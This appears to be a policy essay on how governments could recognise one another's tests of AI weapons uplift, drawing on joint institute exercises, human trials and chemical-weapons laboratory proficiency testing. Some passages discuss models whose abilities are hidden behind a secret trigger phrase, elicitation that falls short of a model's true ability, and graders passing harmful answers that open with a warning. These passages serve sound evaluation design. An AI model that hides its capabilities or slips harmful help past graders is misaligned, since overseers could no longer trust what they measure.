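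The import ban looks hard to apply to software. Border officials can turn away an aircraft, but they cannot easily tell which model a foreign company used to design a product. Chips are easier to control, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes access to them the main incentive by barring countries without a certified regime from importing the most advanced ones. The proposal depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous numbers of these chips, and the paper concedes that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken it.

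Trager and colleagues also consider objections to their design. Inspectors might learn trade secrets or dangerous techniques, which is why they leave the inspection of companies to national regulators. This doesn't remove the risk, because the people who write the standards may need to know how the newest models work. A government could recommend a standard without giving its reasons, but others would find it less convincing. Powerful countries also disagree more about AI than they did about nuclear power, where those with nuclear weapons shared an interest in stopping others from getting them. Some might use monitoring to learn about a rival's companies. A club of allies could start faster and share more, but countries outside it would have less reason to respect its rules.

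The proposal to certify countries' oversight systems assumed that the leading AI countries would soon license developers, but Britain and the United States still do not require tests. It also does not provide for countries to recognise each other's findings. If the United States had a certificate, Britain would know that American law and enforcement met a minimum standard, but it would not receive any American test results.

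### What the EU's AI Act allows

The EU AI Act already has a provision on foreign assessors. Under the July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 39* page, assessment bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of the EU's notified bodies, the organisations that check products before sale. The foreign bodies must meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's preamble connects this to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers to trade, according to *Article 39* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act.

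Article 39 of the EU AI Act, which covers foreign conformity assessment bodies, does not permit the EU to rely on a foreign weapons-risk finding. It belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, such as those that companies use in hiring, and the Act defines conformity assessment as showing that such a system meets that chapter's requirements. General-purpose models, the kind that could help someone build a weapon, have a separate chapter. A US developer that sells a model in the EU must comply with that chapter directly, even if it has no office there.

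Article 39 would be a limited precedent even if legislators extended it to these models. A foreign body would check products against European requirements, much as American certifiers did for telecommunications equipment under the 1998 agreement, so the EU would be trusting that body's work without accepting foreign thresholds. The Commission can presumably read an American finding when it investigates a provider, but Article 39 gives that finding no legal standing.

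### One model by three routes

Suppose a US developer releases a model called Heron 4.0 in March, and the American institute tests it and correctly places it below the agreed threshold. In May the developer releases Heron 4.2, which handles long technical tasks much better and crosses the threshold, though nobody has noticed. What Britain knows in May depends on whether it agreed to recognise the test result, the developer's process or the US oversight system.

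| What Britain recognised | What it knows about Heron 4.0 | What it knows about Heron 4.2 | How it could discover the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding on Heron 4.0 | Version, threshold, tests and result | That no finding exists | Ask for a new test |
| The developer's process | That the developer cleared it | That the developer cleared it | Audit the developer's records |
| The American system | That American rules allowed it | That American rules allowed it | Hear from the US government, or reassess the system |

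A British official who relies on findings can see the gap in May and ask the developer to wait, but one who relies on the developer's process sees nothing unusual. If the company classed Heron 4.2 as a major update, its own tests may reveal the uplift and the process will have worked. If it classed the update as minor, the model carries the same approval as the previous version, and the error may stay hidden until the next audit.

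Approving the American system is more complicated, because it combines the finding with the decision about how to respond. The American institute might test Heron 4.2 and find serious uplift, and the US government might still allow some sales. Unless the agreement required the United States to share the finding, British officials could apply an American policy choice without knowing that one had been made.

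### Combining the approaches

Findings are the best thing to recognise because they give Britain facts about a particular model and leave it free to choose a response. Britain can decide whose findings to accept by approving the other country's institute, much as MAD requires a national inspection programme to be approved before studies from that country's laboratories are accepted. Aviation authorities link approval and acceptance in a similar way. When the FAA notifies a foreign authority that it has serious concerns and will reassess the authority, it freezes flights from that country at current levels and stops accepting the authority's approvals and certificates under their bilateral agreement. Britain could likewise stop accepting new American findings while it investigated doubts about the American institute.

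Britain would still want to test some models itself. Suppose the American institute issues 20 findings in a year and two are wrong. If Britain retests four models chosen at random, and its own tests are always right, the chance that it catches at least one error is

1 − (16 × 15) / (20 × 19) ≈ 37%.

With ten retests the chance rises to 76%. Random checks are therefore a decent way to learn over several years whether an institute is reliable, but they are unlikely to catch a particular dangerous model. Britain would do better to retest mostly models that scored just below the threshold, plus a few chosen at random so that nobody can predict which models won't be retested. The agreement would have to guarantee access for these tests, because the home government can easily obstruct them, as the dispute of September 2026 showed.

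A developer's process is useful for updates, since no institute can issue a full finding every few weeks. The developer could run an agreed set of automated tests on each update and send the results to both governments. A score increase of, say, five points would trigger a new finding. The developer should always compare each update with the last version that the institute fully tested. If it compared each update with the one before, ten updates that each added two points would raise the score by twenty without triggering a new finding. Auditors would also need to check a sample of the updates that passed, because a developer that wanted to avoid a new finding could put less effort into the tests.

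## Can tests run in two countries be shown to measure the same weapons uplift?

A British official who relies on an American finding assumes that a British test of the same model would have produced much the same result. Two test methods are equivalent if their results have been shown to agree within a stated margin. Without an agreed guideline like the ones toxicologists follow, each laboratory must make a series of choices, most of which can change the result.

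### The choices behind a result

| Choice | One laboratory might | Another might |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Imagine an amateur working alone | Imagine a funded group with its own laboratory |
| Participants | Recruit people with no training in biology | Recruit people with a biology degree |
| Comparison group | Give them a web search | Give them last year's AI models |
| Task and endpoint | Set practical work and count only people who finish all of it | Ask for a written plan and give marks for each correct step |
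| Elicitation | Use one standard set of instructions | Spend weeks refining instructions and adding software tools |
| Safeguards | Leave them on, as customers find them | Switch them off, to learn what a user who defeated them would get |
| Scoring | Let an AI model grade the answers | Pay specialists to grade them |
| Threshold | Ask whether the model doubles the success rate | Ask whether it adds ten percentage points |

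A single difference between two tests can reverse the verdict. Suppose the American and British institutes both test Heron 5, a later model from the imaginary developer in the previous section. Each recruits biology students, sets the same harmless stand-in task with the same pass mark, and switches off the model's safeguards. The two governments have agreed that a model crosses the threshold if it at least doubles the success rate. In both countries, 24% of the volunteers who use Heron 5 succeed.

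The British institute gives its comparison group web search, and 10% of them succeed. Heron 5 multiplies that success rate by 2.4, so it crosses the threshold. The American institute gives its comparison group a free AI model from the year before, and 16% succeed. Heron 5 multiplies that rate by only 1.5, so it falls below the threshold.

The British result measures what Heron 5 adds to ordinary research, while the American result measures what its release adds to the AI help people already have. If a treaty bound Britain to accept the American finding, ministers would have a sound result but would not learn from it how much Heron 5 adds to ordinary research. Sharing the American data would not solve this, because the American tests included no one who had only a web search.

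### What happened when institutes tested the same models

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have published three joint exercises. None measured weapons uplift in people, but they show how much competent institutes' results can differ on much simpler tests.

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They described the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On school arithmetic problems Singapore scored the model at 89.9% and the Americans at 96.4%, although both teams had shown it the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and where they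 cut off long answers. Correcting for these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

On a reading comprehension test, the American team scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other teams had used basic ones. No team had made an error, but the British score measured how the model performed with little help, and the American score was closer to what it could do. The higher score matters more for weapons risk, because an attacker has plenty of time to refine instructions.

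The second exercise, in February 2025, was mainly about language, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with requests on topics such as crime and privacy. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese runs on their own systems. The British institute separately ran Mistral Large through two sets of hacking tests, one of them from France.

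An AI model graded the answers to the safeguard tests, and staff at each institute then graded them again. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that the automated and human graders disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. Disagreement exceeded 5% in six of the ten languages. Often the tested model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the automated grader let the answer pass.

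Human grading can also differ between countries. Canadian staff pointed out that some prompts about breaching copyright did not work as tests under Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's poems, for example, came out of copyright there in 2016. Judging weapons advice depends less on local law, but graders would still have to agree on how much detail counts as help.

Nine of the ten members, all except the United States, took part in the July 2025 exercise. It tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In those tests, two automated graders disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from Britain's AI Security Institute. Britain led the hacking tests and ran them with Australia and the EU's AI Office on two open models,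 called Model E and Model F.

After running a common baseline, each of the three changed different settings to see what affected the scores. Rewording the instructions or removing one software tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could use per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The choice of test made the largest difference. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), records that Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts at one set of hacking challenges and 10.5% of attempts at a harder set.

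A model's score also depends on how the laboratory counts successes. Model F had mixed results on 57% of the tasks in the easier set, succeeding in some of its ten attempts and failing in others. A laboratory that counts a task as solved after one success will report a much higher score than one that averages the attempts. Counting a single success may be the better measure for a weapons threat, because an attacker can often try again.

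Some failures came from faults in the tests rather than from the models. A search of the transcripts found signs of a faulty test environment, such as a missing file, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The published accounts also contradict each other about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. According to the full report, Model E lost accuracy at higher temperatures while Model F was hardly affected. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models. The detailed results support the full report, because Model E's average score on the easier challenges fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. An official who had only the summary would have been wrong about both models, which is a good reason for institutes to exchange logs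 along with their conclusions.

Taking part in these exercises is weak evidence that a country could run such tests alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of all three exercises and found that the leading institutes also ran the models. It found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, although Kenyan staff wrote new fraud tasks and Canadian staff translated and graded answers. The documents do not show whether the two countries chose those roles. The paper also found no published exercise later than July 2025.

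### What the institutes have agreed in writing

The fullest written agreement on method from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is *Best Practice*, from July 2026. *Best Practice* covers only automated tests and builds on NIST AI 800-2, American guidance on the same subject. The US testing body CAISI had issued that guidance as a draft for public comment by February, according to NIST.

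Under the guide, testers should decide what they want to measure, and why, before they choose a test. They should refine their instructions on one part of the questions, typically 70% to 80%, and report scores only from separate questions they have not looked at. Otherwise the instructions may suit the questions used to refine them, and the scores may overstate the model's ability. Testers should run each question several times, check automated graders against human ones, and report how uncertain the score is. They should also keep complete logs that include the model version, the company that hosted it, every setting, and whether the safeguards were on.

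An institute that kept such records could explain a surprising score to a foreign partner, much as the three teams did in 2024. But the guide does not ensure that two institutes get the same score. The Network wants testers to grade answers consistently but lets them vary their prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may make another underperform. The British and American teams in the reading test could both have followed the guide and still have got results more than nine points apart.

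The Network also excluded several methods from the guide: red-teaming of safeguards, tests of agents, expert assessment, tests of how a model tends to behave, and human uplift studies. Weapons findings depend heavily on these methods, since automated questions test only what a model knows. The guide does not cover how to interpret results either, including how to get from a score to a finding.

Automated tests were a sensible place to start, since new evaluators will probably run them first. The Network refers readers to other sources for some of the missing subjects, including NIST AI 800-2 for agents and the US research organisation RAND for uplift studies, and may cover them itself later.

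### Two human trials with different answers

Two studies published in February 2026 show how much depends on the missing methods. Both compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet, using leading models from around mid-2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use search engines, videos and websites. For eight weeks the volunteers worked without guidance on five harmless tasks modelled on the stages of making a virus. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

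Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main endpoint. Nine successes among 153 people are too few to show much. Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial expecting success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without.

Pooling the results of all five tasks in a statistical model gave an estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, AI reduces a novice's chances, and at the high end it more than doubles them. A government whose threshold was a doubling could not tell from this evidence whether these AI models reach it.

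The same trial could have had a different main result if it had used a different endpoint. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among volunteers who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Hong and colleagues registered their main endpoint in advance to guard against the charge of picking the most striking result. A foreign institute could just as properly have registered the cell task, and it might then have reported uplift.

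*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave volunteers eight sets of biology problems to solve entirely on a computer, and some worked for up to 13 hours. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy with AI was about 3.4 times accuracy without it. On a test of practical virology questions, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts.

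On one long virology problem, though, AI gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. If so, the comparison group already had much of what the AI would have supplied, and the uplift disappeared for the same reason it shrank in the American test of Heron 5.

The two studies are compatible, since Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could find the right answer and Hong and colleagues measured whether they could carry it out. Volunteers in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the view that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. Zhang and colleagues also drew on a narrower group of people. Only ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered most of the question sets, and 47 others usually did one programming task each. But if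 the American institute had relied on a laboratory trial and the British institute on a computer-based one, the two governments would now hold conflicting findings on much the same models.

Both studies may have missed some of the help that the models could give. In the computer-based study, AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. More experienced users might have got more help from the models, so a laboratory that trained its volunteers better could have measured more uplift from the same models.

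### How many volunteers would it take?

Even if two countries agreed on every choice in the table and ran the same laboratory trial, they would still need to show that their results matched. To do that, the laboratories must show that the results differ by less than a margin they set beforehand. A statistically insignificant difference is not enough, because small trials nearly always produce one.

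Each laboratory needs one group with AI and one without, for four groups in total. A laboratory's uplift is the success rate of its group with AI minus that of its group without. Suppose the success rate is 6% in every group, close to the rates that Hong and colleagues observed, and the margin between the two uplift estimates is five percentage points.

Chance affects the success rate in all four groups. For a success rate *p* and a group of *n* people, the variance from chance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variances of the four groups add up. The usual method then applies two tests, one to rule out that the first laboratory's uplift is five or more points higher, and the other that it is five or more points lower. Allowing a 5% error in each test gives a factor of 1.645. Requiring an 80% chance that two laboratories which truly agree will pass both tests gives a factor of 1.282. The size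 of each group is therefore

*n* = 4 × 0.06 × 0.94 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 773.

That makes about 3,100 people in all, some 20 times as many as in Hong and colleagues' trial. Their volunteers each had 39 four-hour sessions, so a comparison on the same pattern would take roughly 480,000 volunteer hours. Two trials of the original size could not demonstrate agreement within five points even if their estimates were identical, because the uncertainty in the difference between them would be about nine points either way.

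The five-point margin is also generous. When only 6% of people succeed without AI, one laboratory's model could have no effect while the other's raised the success rate to almost 11%, and the two would still count as equivalent. Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed, to about 3,100 in each group and more than 12,000 overall. The formula assumes that the true uplifts at the two laboratories are equal. If they differed by two points, well inside the five-point margin, each group would need about 1,550 people to keep the same chance of passing.

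A better use of 3,100 volunteers would be a single trial run in both countries under one protocol. If half of them used AI and half did not, the trial would measure the uplift to within about 1.7 percentage points. Governments would get a much more precise estimate of the model's uplift, but they would learn little about whether either laboratory could be trusted to test the next model alone.

### Cheaper ways to compare laboratories

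A shared protocol is the simplest way to save money. Before the hacking tests of February 2025, the institutes agreed on how to prompt the model, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that this sped up the review and avoided work reconciling logs afterwards. Computer-based tests also need no volunteers. If a model gets about 60% of an automated test right, two laboratories need about 1,650 answers each to show that their scores agree within five points.

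This kind of agreement can be misleading, because laboratories that share a protocol also share its mistakes. In July 2025 the institutes all used a version of the harder hacking test that the US institute had prepared, so any fault in it would have affected every score alike. If the shared instructions are weak, two countries could agree closely on a score that is far too low. It would be safer to standardize only the questions and grading, let each laboratory prompt the model as well as it can, and treat the higher score as the better estimate unless there is evidence of cheating or a grading error in the logs. A large gap would then be a warning that one side had not tried hard enough.

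Common scoring takes even less work. Each laboratory could send the other a sample of its transcripts to grade without seeing the original marks. If the marks agree, any remaining gap between the laboratories' scores must come from how they ran the model. If they disagree, the graders need clearer rules before anyone compares scores. For weapons tests, this would work only between governments that can exchange dangerous transcripts securely.

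Harmless proxy tasks make trials safer and easier to repeat abroad, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of people needed. Chance has the most effect when about half the people succeed. For the cell-growing task, where success rates were between 55% and 69%, a five-point margin would require about 3,160 people in each group. A ten-point margin, which is easier to defend when success is so common, would require about 790. Recording how far each person got, instead of only whether they finished, should help more. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, which the completion rates did not show. Trials can also give the same people AI for some tasks and not for others, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten non-scientists, so that differences between people don't affect the comparison.

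Governments could also compare only the laboratories' verdicts. In the 2024 reading test, all three institutes would have placed the model above a threshold of 60, despite the gap of more than nine points in their scores. Only the Americans would have placed it above a threshold of 80. Two governments could therefore accept each other's verdicts when a score is well clear of the threshold and require a second test when it falls within, say, ten points. Under that rule, all three scores would have triggered a second test at a threshold of 80, and none would have at 60.

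Two institutes can easily agree on verdicts when most models are harmless. If one model in twenty crosses the threshold, an institute that never finds uplift will agree with a perfectly accurate one 95% of the time, yet miss every model that crosses it. Matching verdicts are therefore weak evidence that two tests measure the same uplift unless the comparison includes several models that do cross the threshold.

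## How can a national laboratory prove that it tests competently?

Two institutes can agree and both be wrong. A government that relies on a foreign institute therefore also needs evidence that the institute tests competently. In other fields, this evidence comes from accreditation and proficiency tests. Under accreditation, an authorised body examines a laboratory and confirms that it is competent for a stated task. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends several laboratories the same item, whose properties the organiser already knows, and scores their answers.

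### What accreditation shows

The main standard is ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories*. It requires a laboratory to have trained staff and suitable equipment, use methods that it has shown to work, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and keep records that let someone retrace a test. The laboratory must also protect its staff from pressure over the results. The accreditation body sends assessors, including specialists in the field, to read the records and watch staff at work, and repeats these visits at intervals. A Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) inspector checks that a laboratory ran and documented a study properly, while an ISO/IEC 17025 assessor also checks that the laboratory can get the right answer.

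Accreditation covers only the tasks in its scope. The EU's *Official Controls Regulation* (2017), for example, requires laboratories that test food for governments to hold accreditation whose scope lists their methods. A fixed list would suit AI testing badly because the methods change within months. Some accreditation bodies grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory adapt its methods within a type of test without applying again. Türkiye's chemical weapons laboratory obtained a flexible scope in 2019, according to its head, Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024), in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*.

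Britain would not have to examine an American accreditation body itself, because accreditation bodies evaluate one another under a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass can join an arrangement for recognising each other's accreditations. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement for laboratories until 1 January 2026, when Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced both ILAC and its counterpart for certifiers, the International Accreditation Forum. Accreditations issued under the old arrangements remain valid, and regional groups still organise the evaluations. The new body also covers organisations that run proficiency tests or produce reference materials (International Bureau of Weights and Measures, *Global ACI*).

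Governments often treat accreditation as most of the proof they need and check the rest themselves. For example, the EU presumes that an accredited laboratory meets most of its requirements for the reference laboratories that check the highest-risk diagnostic tests, according to AgencyIQ's *Commission designates first E.U. Reference Laboratories for class D IVDs*.

An AI institute could probably seek accreditation today for running automated question sets, since the International Network's *Best Practice* guide gives assessors something to check against. Accreditation for testing weapons uplift would be much harder to get. The standard lets a laboratory use its own method if it shows that the method works. For a cheap test of uplift, that would mean showing that its scores predict the results of trials with people, and too few of those trials exist to show this. The accreditation body would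 also need an assessor who understands the tests, has clearance to see the classified ones and doesn't work for the institute, and many countries may have no such person.

### How chemical weapons laboratories prove themselves

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. It sends samples that its inspectors collect, at a factory or after an alleged attack, to national laboratories it has designated. Any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation, and the OPCW doesn't reveal which ones worked on a case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. A positive result may amount to accusing a government of a crime, so member states care a great deal about whether the laboratories are competent.

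The OPCW organises two proficiency tests a year for laboratories that analyse environmental samples. In each round, one laboratory helps prepare the samples and another helps grade the reports. The preparers add a few weapons-related chemicals to a solid or a liquid, at 1 to 50 parts per million, and often add something like diesel fuel to make them harder to find (Koester, Alfaro and colleagues, 2026, *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*). Each participant gets two sets of three samples. Each set has a sample containing the test chemicals, a blank made of similar material with nothing added, and a sample containing known control chemicals. Participants have 15 days to identify the test chemicals, confirm each by at least two techniques, and report.

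A laboratory gets an A if it identifies every chemical with enough supporting data, and a B if it misses one. If it misses more, it gets a C for finding more than half or a D for finding fewer than half. Bekiroğlu Ataş also lists an F for reporting a chemical that isn't there or sending the report late.

The OPCW (2026) evaluation of the 58th round, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, shows how much supporting data matters. South Korea's defence development agency prepared the samples with seven test chemicals, and a Spanish military research laboratory graded the reports. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 got an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. Seven of the eight laboratories with a B named all seven chemicals but lacked enough data for one. Hungary's military laboratory also named all seven but got a D because its data was insufficient for every one. Under the same rule, an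 AI institute would get no credit for a correct verdict that its logs couldn't support.

To be designated, a laboratory needs ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for analysing chemical warfare agents and must have taken part in at least three of the last five test rounds. Its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B, as set out in OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). It can therefore miss only one chemical in three rounds. If each round has seven chemicals, a laboratory that handles each one correctly 99% of the time has a 98% chance of meeting the grade requirement, compared with 36% for a laboratory that does so 90% of the time.

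A laboratory needs the same record to keep its designation, and normally has to take part every year. After a bad result, the OPCW can suspend a laboratory or withdraw its designation. In either case it stops sending the laboratory real samples, though it can still give it other work. Any participant that made an error must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can enter another round. In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of them suspended. Judging by the published grades, the four were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, since no others had a C or a D among their last three results. The Japanese laboratory's last three were C, C and B, so two more As would give it a passing record.

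Good work on real samples can take the place of a test. Under OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory can earn an A for the next round if it analyses real samples well and doing so took at least as much work as a normal test. The OPCW can judge the quality of the analysis because it sends control samples with known chemicals alongside the real ones.

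The designated laboratories include two each from China, Russia and the United States, one each from Britain and Iran, and others from India and Pakistan. These laboratories set and mark one another's tests. A British government laboratory helped design and prepare the samples for the 56th round in 2024, as its staff describe in Wired-GOV's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, and both Russian laboratories got an A in that round. In an earlier round, a Chinese military laboratory graded the report of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*.

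Rival states can accept this grading partly because the grader has little room for favouritism. The preparers know what they put in the samples, and participants can challenge the grades they receive. In the 58th round, participants discussed a preliminary report with OPCW staff and had two weeks to object. But agreement on which laboratories are competent has not prevented disputes over cases such as the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury.

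### Scoring a measured value

A chemical is either in the sample or not, whereas an AI institute usually reports a number, such as the share of tasks a model solves. Calibration laboratories, which also report numbers, often use the E-n score. It divides the gap between the laboratory's value and the reference value by their combined uncertainty:

*E*ₙ = (*x* − *r*) / √(*U*ₓ² + *U*ᵣ²)

Here *x* is the laboratory's value, *r* is the reference value, and *U*ₓ and *U*ᵣ are their uncertainties, usually 95% ranges. A score between −1 and 1 passes.

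Suppose a reference model solves 0.40 ± 0.05 of a set of tasks. An institute that reports 0.34 ± 0.06 is off by −0.06, which divided by the combined uncertainty of 0.078 gives a score of about −0.8, and it passes. An institute that reports 0.20 ± 0.06 scores about −2.6 and fails. But if the second institute had reported the same wrong estimate with an uncertainty of 0.25, it would have scored about −0.8 and passed.

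The organiser therefore has to cap the uncertainty that a laboratory may claim. At a success rate near one-third, an institute needs about 240 separate answers to bring the uncertainty from chance down to 0.06. With about 14 answers, that uncertainty would be 0.25. With a cap of 0.08, any institute more than about 0.09 away from the reference value would fail.

Institutes can also pass every round while always erring in the same direction. An unbiased institute would score −0.8 or lower about 6% of the time, and in three successive rounds about once in 5,000 tries. An institute with that record has passed each round but almost certainly underestimates what models can do. That is the dangerous error for weapons risk, so the organiser should track the sign of the scores as well as their size.

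### A proficiency test for AI institutes

An AI version would need reference models, whose ability on the chosen tasks is already established. The organiser could ask several strong teams to spend weeks trying to get the best performance from a model, check their logs for cheating and grading errors, and use the best valid score as the reference value. A cleverer method would be to train a model to do the tasks well only when its instructions contain a secret phrase. The organiser could use the phrase to measure the full ability, and participants would have to find that ability without it. This method comes closest to adding a chemical to a sample, because the organiser put the ability there. However, an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to uncover than one that a model has but rarely shows.

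Reference values can be wrong even in chemistry. In the OPCW's 54th round, Livermore's chemists found a high-confidence match for an unknown substance in a standard database. Koester and colleagues recount that the team made the suggested chemical to check, and it didn't match the sample. The database entry was wrong, and the substance was a different chemical with the same formula. The organiser of an AI testing round should therefore have a second team confirm each reference value and let participants challenge it.

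The tasks should be harmless stand-ins, such as finding faults in ordinary laboratory procedures or breaking into dummy computer systems, so that countries that can't exchange weapons secrets could take the same test. The OPCW can also avoid sending out weapons. In its 54th round, the disputed substance was a breakdown product of a blister agent, which is a sign of the weapon but not a weapon itself. But stand-in tasks can't test whether an institute's specialists would recognise correct weapons advice, so close allies would need an additional, classified round for that.

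Participants should also work blind. In each round, the organiser could send each institute four models under code names, some above an agreed threshold and some below it, without saying how many of each. Those below the threshold would serve the same purpose as the OPCW's blanks, exposing an institute that reports uplift in every model to be safe. If an institute had to classify at least 11 of 12 models correctly over three rounds, one that is right 95% of the time would have an 88% chance of passing, compared with 27% for one that is right 80% of the time and about 0.3% for one that guesses.

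Models are harder to disguise than soil samples. Staff may recognise a model by its style or ask it who made it, so the organiser would have to retrain models to hide such clues. Participants would also know that they were taking a test. A British scientist describes the OPCW's 15-day test as stressful, with long hours and weekend work, which suggests that proficiency tests measure a laboratory at its best. Control samples sent with real ones give a better idea of ordinary work. The AI equivalent would be a reference model presented to the institute as a new commercial model. This would require the developer's help, since institutes usually test new models through the developer's own systems.

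The OPCW's grading would need to penalize misses more heavily for AI assessments. Koester and colleagues report that a laboratory fails and loses its designation if it misidentifies a chemical, but usually loses only a grade if it misses one. That makes sense when a false positive could lead to a false accusation. With an AI model, a false alarm delays a product, while missed uplift could contribute to an attack.

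### Scoring elicitation separately

A single score would hide the most important difference between AI institutes, which is how well they draw out a model's ability. That difference probably explains most of the gap between the British and American scores in the 2024 reading test. An organiser could measure this skill separately by running the test in two parts.

In the first part, every institute would run the same model with the same fixed instructions and grade the answers. The E-n score would show whether it could run a test and report the result accurately. In the second part, each institute would get the model to perform as well as it could. The elicitation score would be the share of the hidden ability that it found:

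elicitation score = (institute's result − result with basic instructions) / (reference value − result with basic instructions).

If the reference model solves 22% of the tasks with basic instructions and 40% at its best, an institute that gets it to solve 34% has achieved 12 of the possible 18 percentage points of improvement, for a score of two-thirds. An institute that stops at 22% scores zero, however accurate it was in the first part. A recognising state could accept findings only from institutes that score at least, say, 80%. Alternatively, it could accept weaker institutes' findings of serious uplift but not their findings of no serious uplift. The second rule makes sense because weak elicitation rarely leads to false findings of uplift.

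The organiser should also limit participants' staff time and computing power, based on a normal pre-release test. An institute that finds all the hidden ability in two months may find very little in the week or two that a developer allows.

### Who would own the reference models?

A developer could cheaply supply good reference models, but it would then be helping to choose who judges its products. If a national institute owned the models, other countries would suspect that its staff had practised on them. An international secretariat would look more neutral, but it would need secure computers and staff skilled enough to work at a leading AI company.

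The OPCW's approach seems best. A different pair of institutes could prepare and grade each round, under an organiser accredited to ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for proficiency-test organisers. The Dutch accreditation body has accredited the OPCW's own laboratory to this standard. In the OPCW's tests, preparing or grading counts as taking part, and the two laboratories that did this work in the 58th round each got an A. For AI, however, this credit should not replace an elicitation test for long, because preparing a model doesn't show that an institute can uncover an ability that someone else has hidden.

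An organiser that kept the models on its own computers could stop participants from copying them or training their own models to imitate them. But some elicitation methods involve retraining the model, which participants could do only if the organiser offered retraining as a service or sent them the model. Open models avoid this problem but let participants practise in advance. The organiser could start from an open model and keep its modifications secret until the round ended.

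A stored model doesn't change, but its reference value can go out of date quickly. If an institute finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities and reports 0.52 ± 0.06 against the reference of 0.40 ± 0.05, its E-n score is about 1.5, and the institute fails because it did better than the reference teams. The organiser would have to check unusually high results and raise the reference value when they were confirmed. Tasks also stop being useful once they appear online and developers train new models on them. And competence with last year's chatbots is weak evidence that an institute can test models that work for hours with software tools.

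An AI programme would therefore need new reference models for each round, at least twice a year, with one old model repeated to show whether institutes were improving. Each set would take several expert teams weeks of work, but the Network's last published joint exercise dates from July 2025. Smaller institutes would also need training. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries, found most of them weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions. The OPCW pairs laboratories that want designation with experienced ones, which host their staff for practical training. AI institutes could do the same.

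### A skilled laboratory that lied

The Moscow anti-doping laboratory shows that these methods can't detect deliberate falsification. It held accreditation from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which requires laboratories to meet ISO/IEC 17025 and to analyse test samples regularly. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA appointed to investigate, reported in 2016 that the laboratory had hidden positive results for years on instructions from Russia's sports ministry. When a first screening found a banned drug, the laboratory told the ministry, and a deputy minister decided whether to protect the athlete. If he chose to, staff recorded the sample as negative.

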